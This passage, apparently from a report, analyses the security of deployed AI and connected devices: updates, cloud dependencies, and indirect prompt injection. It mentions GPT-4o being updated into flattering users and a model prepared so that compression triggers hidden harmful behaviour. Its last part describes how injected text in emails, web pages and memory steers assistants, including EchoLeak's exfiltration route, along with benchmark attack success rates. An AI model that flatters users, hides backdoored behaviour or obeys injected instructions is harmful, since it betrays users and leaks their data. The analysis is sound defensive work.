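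A model can also change between testing and release. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research showing that someone can prepare a model so that compression triggers harmful behavior, which a test of the uncompressed model would not detect.

A common defense against bad updates is to wait before installing them. The table shows the effect of a one-week wait in five of these cases.

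| Update | Reach | Time to detection | Time to reversal | Would a week's wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | Fewer than 18,000 customers | 8.5 months | Clean version within days of detection, intruders removed much later | No |
| Amazon Q | Nearly a million installations of the extension, across all versions | Six days at most | The same six days | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw, about ten days to repair | Yes, but customers could not delay these files |
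| GPT-4o | About 500 million weekly users | Two or three days | About five days | Yes, but ChatGPT users had no such option |
| Grok's instructions | People reading Grok's posts on X | Within 16 hours | 16 hours | Yes, but users had no such option |

Waiting to install updates would have avoided every fault that appeared quickly. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders were trying to avoid detection. Waiting also works only if other people install the update first. If every customer waited a week, the fault would appear a week later and affect just as many of them. In a staged rollout, the maker addresses this by choosing a small group to receive the update first and watching for faults before continuing. After the crash, CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for its configuration files and gave customers control over when to accept them.

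### When does an update require a new assessment?

Regulators traditionally approved a fixed design and treated a changed design as a new product. That doesn't work for a product that changes every month. Three sets of rules are now meant to separate the updates that need a new assessment from those that don't.

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates for vehicles. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States is not a party to the underlying agreement. The approval authority inspects the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for three years. The manufacturer must then examine every update, record whether it affects anything the vehicle's approval covered, and keep track of which approved software each car runs. The car must verify that an update is authentic and, if installation fails, return to the earlier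 version or to a safe state. If an update affects the vehicle's approved characteristics, a new assessment is needed and the manufacturer must return to the authority for an extension or a new approval, while for other updates the manufacturer's own records are enough.

The FDA can authorize some updates to medical devices that contain AI before they are made, through a **predetermined change control plan**. Congress created the legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance in December 2024. A company applying to sell a device can describe the changes it expects to make later, how it will train and test each new version, and what risks the changes carry. For example, a company with a model that reads scans might propose to retrain it on images from more hospitals, and commit to the test data and the accuracy that each version must reach. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the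 company can make those changes without a new submission. It still needs one for a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that substantially alters what the device is for.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider decided in advance and documented do not count. Providers assess many kinds of high-risk system themselves, so a new assessment need not involve an outsider.

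The FDA's plan has the strictest definition of a foreseen change, because the agency reviews the list of changes and the tests beforehand. Under the UN regulation, the authority mostly reviews the manufacturer's process for updates. But in all three, the manufacturer judges each update first, and the regulator may not be told about an update the manufacturer considers minor.

None of these rules would have stopped the GPT-4o update, since a general chatbot is neither a car nor a medical device, and ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use under the Act. The update is still a useful test of the approach. OpenAI thought it was improving the model's personality and had favorable test results. A company in that position would probably have sincerely classed the update as minor. An FDA-style plan might have done better by requiring tests chosen in advance, but only if those tests had covered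 flattery.

The three triggers are even less relevant to SolarWinds, because they apply to changes the manufacturer knows it is making, and SolarWinds didn't know that attackers had added code to its update. This is partly why vehicle makers also have to meet Regulation 155, a companion UN rule on cybersecurity.

### The case for updating anyway

A device that can't receive updates keeps every flaw it had when it was assessed, including those nobody had found. The number of these flaws that attackers know about can only grow, so a system that never changes isn't necessarily the safest. AI has made that number grow faster, and the emergency fixes to PHP in October 2026 show how little time this can leave to respond.

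Roughly 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) noted in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, had been there for more than a decade.

PHP developers had nearly fixed one of them earlier. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could show how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural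 failure".

AI tools changed how urgent the flaw looked. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif and a team at OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw, now with a demonstrated way to exploit it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That fits the public evidence, although a human had noticed part of the problem two years earlier.

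The maintainers then needed 71 days to prepare and coordinate a fix, and lost control of the timing at the end, when the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. The fix came out less than 23 hours later, at 13:40 UTC the next day, according to a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before the fix, and reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

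The rush after the release was predictable, because anyone who compares a fix with the old version can see where the flaw is. The Foundation was angry with Chainguard, a software distributor, for publishing the fix some hours early, because attackers could study it while everyone else was still waiting. Greig (2026) received no comment from Chainguard for *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Even after an orderly release, anybody who can't install the fix still has the flaw, and attackers can now look it up. A one-week wait would have avoided the faulty CrowdStrike file, but it would have been a bad policy here.

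Many systems could not get the fix quickly. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, about 15 percent, used versions so old that the project no longer fixes them. Not every address on the list was necessarily vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

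Owners of cameras, routers, storage devices and building controls were worse off. PHP often runs the settings page on these devices, and Knake (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell* that owners can't repair it themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB were among the companies that confirmed flaws in some of their industrial products.

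Isolation gives owners more time when repairs are slow, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a device he can't contact. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria advised repairing public websites first and treating old routers and storage boxes as low risk, provided that untrusted networks can't reach them. But owners are often wrong about whether those networks can reach a device, as McGurk's assessments showed. A device whose owner wrongly believes it is isolated is less secure than one whose owner knows it is exposed, because the mistaken owner will see no hurry to repair it and may have cut off the channel through which the repair would have come.

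The damage from PHP2Shell seems to have been modest, at least at first. Whittaker reported at the end of October that the expected wave of mass break-ins had not come, and around the same time Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no confirmed breaches. Both attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The episode is evidence of how quickly a problem can become urgent, since one that had sat unresolved for two years became an emergency in ten weeks, but it doesn't prove that unrepaired devices soon get broken into.

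Installing a fix may not be enough, either. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws in November, one of them because the October fix had been incomplete. AI seems to be speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. The PHP Foundation counted 15 published vulnerabilities since July 1, plus more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every fix.

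Refusing updates is usually riskier than accepting them for a device that outsiders can reach. A system with a real air gap and little authority can more safely wait, if someone has checked the gap recently. In both cases, it helps to separate repairs from changes in behavior. The FDA already does this to some extent, since a change that a company makes solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity does not normally need a new submission. A hospital that runs its own model, as Magdeburg does, could install security fixes for the server at once and hold back a new model until it had repeated its tests. Some AI safety plans assume that the deployed model is the one somebody tested. The hospital could check this, but ChatGPT's users in April 2025 could not, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers.

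## Who can reach a deployed AI through the cloud services it depends on?

Most people who use an AI product rely on a model that runs on the maker's computers, or inside a car or robot that stays in constant contact with them. Even owners who secure everything in their own building depend on how well the maker secures its servers. Researchers have used weaknesses in those servers to unlock a car and look through robots' cameras, and criminals have used stolen credentials to copy companies' customer records.

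### What a robot vacuum is connected to

A home router blocks connections that start outside the home, so a stranger can't contact a robot vacuum directly, and neither can the owner's phone when the owner is at work. Makers solve this by having the robot contact their server when it switches on and keep the connection open. The phone connects to the same server, which passes commands to the robot and sends pictures back.

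The robot is therefore closed to the internet in the ordinary sense, but anyone whose commands the server accepts can control it. The server has to check who is sending a command and whether that person may use this robot. A login system does the first check and then issues an access token, a string of characters that the app sends with later requests instead of a password. Anyone who copies a token can usually use it from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it.

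The maker has other channels to the robot. The robot sends telemetry, regular reports on its condition. Remote support lets the maker's staff inspect or operate it, and updates arrive over the same connection. The maker rents servers from a cloud provider and may pay another company for the AI model. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count all these suppliers as part of an AI system's supply chain. They warn of "common-mode" risk, in which organizations that look independent fail together because they share a supplier.

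When robots share a server, one break-in can compromise all of them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of being broken into each year. If the break-ins are independent, intruders get into about 100 robots a year and almost certainly never into all of them. Now suppose that the robots are perfectly secure, but their shared server has a 1 percent chance of being broken into each year. The average is still 100 robots a year, but nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year an intruder gets into all 10,000. The owner of one robot runs the same risk either way, but a regulator worried about thousands of robots misbehaving at once should much prefer the independent break-ins.

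### Three demonstrations

The Romo is a robot vacuum made by DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that the servers then accepted his token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* adds that he could watch their live cameras and turn on their microphones. His token was genuine, and DJI's servers apparently identified him correctly but failed to check which robots were his.

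Popular Science also reproduces a social media post that puts the number of robots at over 10,000. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the flaw also affected some of the company's power stations, which may explain the difference. DJI says it found the flaw during a routine review in late January 2026, before two outside researchers reported it. It found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, but it described the activity it saw as "primarily" researchers' testing, which leaves open the possibility that some of it was not.

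DJI's statement lists three security certifications for the Romo. If the Romo already held them in January, they did not prevent Azdoufal from obtaining the data. DJI keeps the data on servers in the United States, but TechSpot pointed out that Azdoufal had obtained it from Spain. A server's location affects which country's laws apply to it, but has little to do with who can log in.

Subaru's Starlink service, which is unrelated to the satellite network, lets owners unlock or start their cars from a phone. Sam Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how he and Shubham Shah looked for weaknesses in it in November 2024. The customers' app was well protected, so they turned to a website for Subaru's employees, where a flaw let them take over an employee's account. With just a car's license plate, they could then start, stop, lock, unlock and locate practically any Starlink-connected Subaru in the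 United States, Canada and Japan.

Curry tried it on his mother's 2023 Impreza and retrieved about 1,600 locations covering a year of her driving. A friend agreed to let the pair unlock her car, and she received no message that anyone had added a user or opened the doors. The pair gained this access without attacking a car, but they had less control than Miller and Valasek had over the Jeep, because nothing Curry lists would have let them control the brakes or steering.

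Subaru repaired the website the next day, and Curry wrote that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously. The repair stopped outsiders from taking over employees' accounts, but it presumably left the employees' own access alone, because they need it to do their jobs. Curry remarked that a teenage employee in Texas could look up a Californian customer's billing details without raising any alarm. If a threat model includes insiders, the people who can reach the car include the car maker's support staff.

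In the third demonstration, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service that started automatically. Anyone with the right key could control the robot and see through its cameras. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal notice of the flaw, adds that an intruder could use the robot to get into its owner's network from behind the firewall.

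SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that Makris and Finisterre found records of 1,919 robots that had connected to the service at some point. Only two were still active, so a stranger could have controlled far fewer robots that week than the headline suggests. The researchers couldn't tell whether Unitree had put the service there deliberately or had abandoned a half-built product and forgotten to remove it, but an owner listing the robot's channels would need to include it either way.

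Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of traffic from Unitree's newer humanoid robot, the G1, and found that it sent telemetry to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the user. The telemetry covered the battery, the joints, the computer's workload and which of the robot's services were switched on. The researchers call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which goes beyond what they recorded. The G1 has cameras, microphones and software that could stream from them, but the researchers could not confirm that it had sent any sound or pictures to the company.

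Robots in a fleet can also have the same flaw even if they don't share a server. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published another weakness in several Unitree robots, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use during setup. An attacker has to be within radio range, but one infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The robots were all vulnerable because they ran the same software with the same built-in keys. Disconnecting them from Unitree's cloud would not have removed the flaw, and it could have made a fix harder to deliver.

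### A theft through a chat agent

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To let Drift record those conversations in their other systems, companies gave it tokens for Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, and for services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Drift stored these tokens so it could work without an employee logging in each time.

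An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and stole customers' tokens. The Record attributes these findings to an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts.

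One of Google's security researchers told CyberScoop that the team knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. By the time The Hacker News (2025) reported Mandiant's findings in September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The true number is probably between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may not have wanted to announce a loss.

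Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, explain that the thief or thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. People often paste such credentials into customer-support messages. A company might therefore have to worry about a system it had never connected to Drift, because someone had once typed that system's password into one that was connected.

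Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's researchers corrected this on August 28, after finding that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They told every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially stolen. Salesloft's first alert, on August 20, had asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without indicating that anyone had stolen anything (Krebs on Security, 2025).

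The thief did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself. He used valid tokens to do things that Drift had permission to do, which is one reason this kind of theft is hard to notice. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs, calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl". In a survey by the security company Thales, cited by Lichtenberg, 67 percent of organizations whose cloud systems had been attacked said that credential theft was used against the software that manages those systems. Thales sells protection against credential theft, so it has an interest in the result, but the Drift case fits the finding well.

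The AI model in Drift seems to have played no part in this. Nobody had to trick it, and a safety test of its answers would have found nothing wrong. Drift was valuable to a thief because it held a collection of other companies' tokens, and any AI assistant that connects to its customers' email and files needs a similar collection.

### When the service stops

A product that needs its maker's servers also stops working properly when those servers are unavailable or overloaded, even without a break-in.

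On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Enough of them requested confirmation at about the same time to create a backlog, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion.

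Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits, but an example with invented numbers shows how a service can work well for years and then fail within half an hour. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, cars rarely wait long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and a car joining it after 20 minutes will wait 10 minutes for an answer. Cars normally need help at different times, but the power failure gave hundreds of them the same problem at once.

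According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately would struggle to do that.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. After the failure, it gave the whole fleet information about power outages so that the cars could proceed more decisively. The cars therefore send fewer requests and humans check less, which is a reasonable trade if the cars handle dark signals well. During the outage, Waymo also paused the service and told its cars to pull over, which it could do only because it could reach all of them.

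Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, as saying regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be a harder test than the outage because it might also damage the mobile network, and requests for help would then fail to arrive rather than wait in a queue.

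At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The bar applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the only way to ensure compliance, presumably because the company couldn't check the nationalities of hundreds of millions of users that evening.

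The directive was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license to export or transfer the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to providing access to a model, as well as to the model itself. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, though an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it.

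The government was concerned that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other companies' models could already do what the jailbroken model had done. The government relented in stages, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June and allowing Fable back worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

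For those weeks, products that businesses had built on Fable did not work, although nothing on the businesses' own computers had changed. A business could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which the directive did not cover, but it would have had to repeat any tests it had done on Fable. A similar order to Meta might stop people from downloading its models, but it could not switch off the copy that University Medicine Magdeburg already has.

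### The case for central hosting

The channels that expose a fleet also let its maker watch for misuse, repair flaws quickly and withdraw a dangerous product. A self-hosted copy lacks these safeguards unless its owner provides them, so exposure alone is not enough reason for everyone to run AI on their own machines.

Monitoring is central to how Anthropic defends Fable. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with detection. This monitoring would not work if customers ran the model themselves, because Anthropic would not see their requests. Someone who downloads a model can also spend as long as they like trying to remove its safeguards in private.

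The drawback is that the provider holds the data. A hospital that bought its own server to keep patient records away from outside companies would not welcome a 30-day archive of its doctors' questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on what the model can do. It makes more sense for a model that could help someone attack a power grid than for one that summarizes discharge letters.

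The case for faster repair is stronger, as the table shows.

| System | Time to repair | What customers had to do | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Starlink | 16 hours after the report | Nothing | None |
| DJI Romo | About two weeks after DJI found the flaw | Nothing | None found by DJI |
| Unitree Go1 | Two days after publication, but almost 16 months after a first warning | Nothing to cancel the key, some technical work to remove the service | None known |
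| Salesloft Drift | Salesforce tokens cancelled 12 days after the theft began, others later | Replace tokens and any passwords in the stolen data | Yes |

By comparison, a fifth of the cars in the Jeep recall still had the old software a year later, because their owners had to act to get the update. One way to compare the two kinds of flaw is to multiply the number of exposed devices by the days they stay exposed. For the Romo, 7,000 vacuums over 14 days makes about 98,000 device-days after DJI found the flaw. If the flaw had been in the vacuums themselves and owners had fixed it at the pace of the Jeep recall, 1,400 vacuums would have stayed vulnerable for the whole year, and those alone would account for 511,000 device-days.

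This comparison overstates the advantage of central hosting if one intruder can use a server flaw against every device on the first day. Two weeks is plenty of time to do harm with 7,000 cameras, whereas an attacker targeting separate vacuums might have to find and enter each home network. The comparison also counts only the time after somebody noticed the flaw. Still, fast repair is a large advantage, particularly against flaws that honest researchers find first.

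The advantage depends on the maker acting. Unitree received a first, unconfirmed warning about the Go1's hidden service in December 2023 but cancelled the key only in March 2025, after the researchers had made the matter public. The service remained on the robots, so a new key would give access to them again. For Drift's customers, even fast cancellation was not enough, because cancelling a token does not retrieve data that a thief has already copied. Central record-keeping did help them, because Salesforce's logs survived even though the thief deleted some traces of his searches. Customers could use those logs to look for signs of what he had taken.

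The power to recall a product is harder to judge, since Anthropic used it in June under an order that it considered mistaken. The same power would be very valuable if a widely used model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants this to happen under a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is about who may use the power and on what evidence. It doesn't arise for models that people can download, because those can't be recalled.

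Customers can reduce their exposure without giving up central hosting. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an AI system's permissions, its connections and the damage it could do. The Drift theft is some evidence that this works, because the thief could read email only in the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. A company that rents a model can also keep a second, already tested model ready in case the first suddenly becomes unavailable.

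None of this would have helped Romo owners much. Putting the vacuum on a separate home network would have protected their other devices, but the camera would still have sent its pictures through DJI's servers. Short of unplugging the vacuum, owners had to rely on DJI to make the missing check.

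## How does retrieved text reach a model that outsiders cannot log in to?

Someone without an account can influence a language model by writing a text that the model later reads. By contrast, whoever stole records through Drift needed tokens, and the researchers who unlocked a friend's Subaru needed an employee's account. Even if the hospital in Magdeburg put its model behind a firewall and vetted every employee with a login, whoever wrote a letter from another clinic could influence the model once a doctor asked it to summarize the letter.

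### Why reading is a channel

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of text. The developer's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's request and then whatever the software has retrieved. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give less weight to a web page than to the user. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and no separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in a retrieved document as a request.

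Older software had a similar weakness. People could type database commands into a web form, and the database would run them. Programmers learned to prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a message is the command and which is data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that such checks don't work reliably for a language model, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check against.

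*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user attacks a model through text it processes. Earlier research had mostly studied users who typed malicious prompts themselves. Greshake's team found that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing chat assistant when a user had it open beside the page. An outsider could also send the text by email or get a user to paste it in. The team compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

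They also pointed out that an offline model is exposed if it retrieves from a collection of files in which someone has planted a document. An air gap therefore doesn't prevent outsiders from reaching the model this way, even though they can't log in to it. At Natanz, someone had to carry in a drive with malware on it, but here an ordinary PDF would be enough. How much harm outsiders can do depends largely on which tools the model can use.

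### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. Only people with a company login can ask it questions. Microsoft had also built a filter to catch injected instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and used an allowlist to limit where the answers could load content from.

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported a flaw to Microsoft, later known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider get around Copilot's safeguards by sending an employee one email. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, hidden instructions in the email could make Copilot send confidential material out through a Microsoft service on the allowlist, without the employee clicking anything.

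Microsoft had built a filter for instructions in outsiders' emails, so it evidently knew about that channel. Like the owners in ESET's cases, it wrongly thought the channel was closed. The route the data took out is a better example of a channel that was overlooked. The service on the allowlist belonged to Microsoft and was harmless in itself, but it could fetch content from other addresses on request. Closing either the inbound or the outbound channel would have stopped the theft.

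Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The company and Aim Security made the flaw public on June 11. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages from Copilot in certain contexts. This restores a boundary between outsiders and Copilot, but makes Copilot less useful to people who write to anyone outside the company for work.

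Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. It affected a real product, but there is no known victim. They also write that such attacks had been largely considered theoretical, which gives too little weight to the demonstration against Bing two years earlier. EchoLeak added evidence that a large company could anticipate the problem, build several defenses against it and still miss a way through.

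### Memory makes it last

A model without memory carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so a poisoned web page can affect only the conversations in which the model reads it.

Many assistants now keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of an unfinished project. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts long-term memory among the core components of an agent. If injected text gets into the notes, the software loads it at the start of later sessions, even if the assistant reads nothing from outside in those sessions. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the text from the notes. The text may also look more trustworthy because it now comes from the assistant's own records.

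Greshake and colleagues described this possibility in 2023. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats it as a growing threat, because a rising share of what its agents read survives from one session to the next. Anthropic's engineers expect software will increasingly have to check these notes whenever an agent starts.

Memory also means that a system can change after somebody assesses it, even if the model's weights stay the same. An assessor who tests the system with empty notes has not tested the assistant that an employee has used for six months. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between uses would prevent this, but it would also remove a feature that users like.

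### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave participants one place to write, such as the body of an email, and specified a harmful action they had to make the model take. In most scenarios, the model's final answer also had to look normal. In one, participants had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Blocking outbound connections would not prevent that harm, because the attack does not require sending any data out of the system.

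About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas. Because the participants could see the conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually can't, Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound applies only to attackers no better than the participants.

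Newer models resist attacks better. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The success rate rose to 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is 9.5 percent. The measured figure is lower, although an attacker who learns from failure should succeed more often than one who doesn't.

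This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and attempts succeed 10 percent of the time in one and never in the others. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1 percent, as for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken that one scenario, so the success rate is 1 percent, instead of the 9.5 percent expected if all the scenarios were equally hard.

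The comparison can't establish even this much for Opus 4.7 itself, because "roughly 0.1 percent" is rounded. A true rate of 0.057 percent would also round to 0.1 percent, and it would give about 5.5 percent after 100 independent attempts. Other models provide clearer evidence. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the last three models come from the system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

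| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so it makes sense to compare figures within a row, not between rows. In every row, repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than they would if the attempts were independent.

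Opus 5's results on operating a computer through its screen show the unevenness. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent. The average would greatly understate the risk for a company whose product resembled that scenario.

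### Which number to believe

Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark on which Opus 4.7 scored 0.1 percent, because its models had been near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked against several models. Opus 5 was the most resistant model on this test. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company, with an attack success rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts.

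Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', and the rankings depend heavily on the test. On the benchmark Anthropic chose, Sol was the most resistant of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions, followed by Terra and then Luna. OpenAI's own test of indirect injection put them in the opposite order, with average attack success of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

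One company's tests of the same model can produce very different results. Claude Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the new benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6 percent within 15 attempts. But when professional attackers targeted it in a web browser without extra safeguards, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 5. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack worked in a restricted coding environment, but when the model worked through a graphical interface, the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

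Test results also depend on the attacker, which may be weaker against one company's models if it was trained against another's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another use of Shade, in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions with real agents, inserted an injection into each at a point an outsider could plausibly write to, and replayed the sessions on the model under test. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models.

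The most recent results show further improvement. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a result from OpenAI that implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for instructions that arrive directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. That progress matters because companies are likely to give cheap models much of their routine reading.

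Many organizations run older or weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many old and new models, found that an average of 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded when another language model judged the outcome, and 15.4 percent when fixed rules did. A freely available model on a hospital's own server may not resist attacks as well as Opus 5 does.

### Restricting what the text can cause

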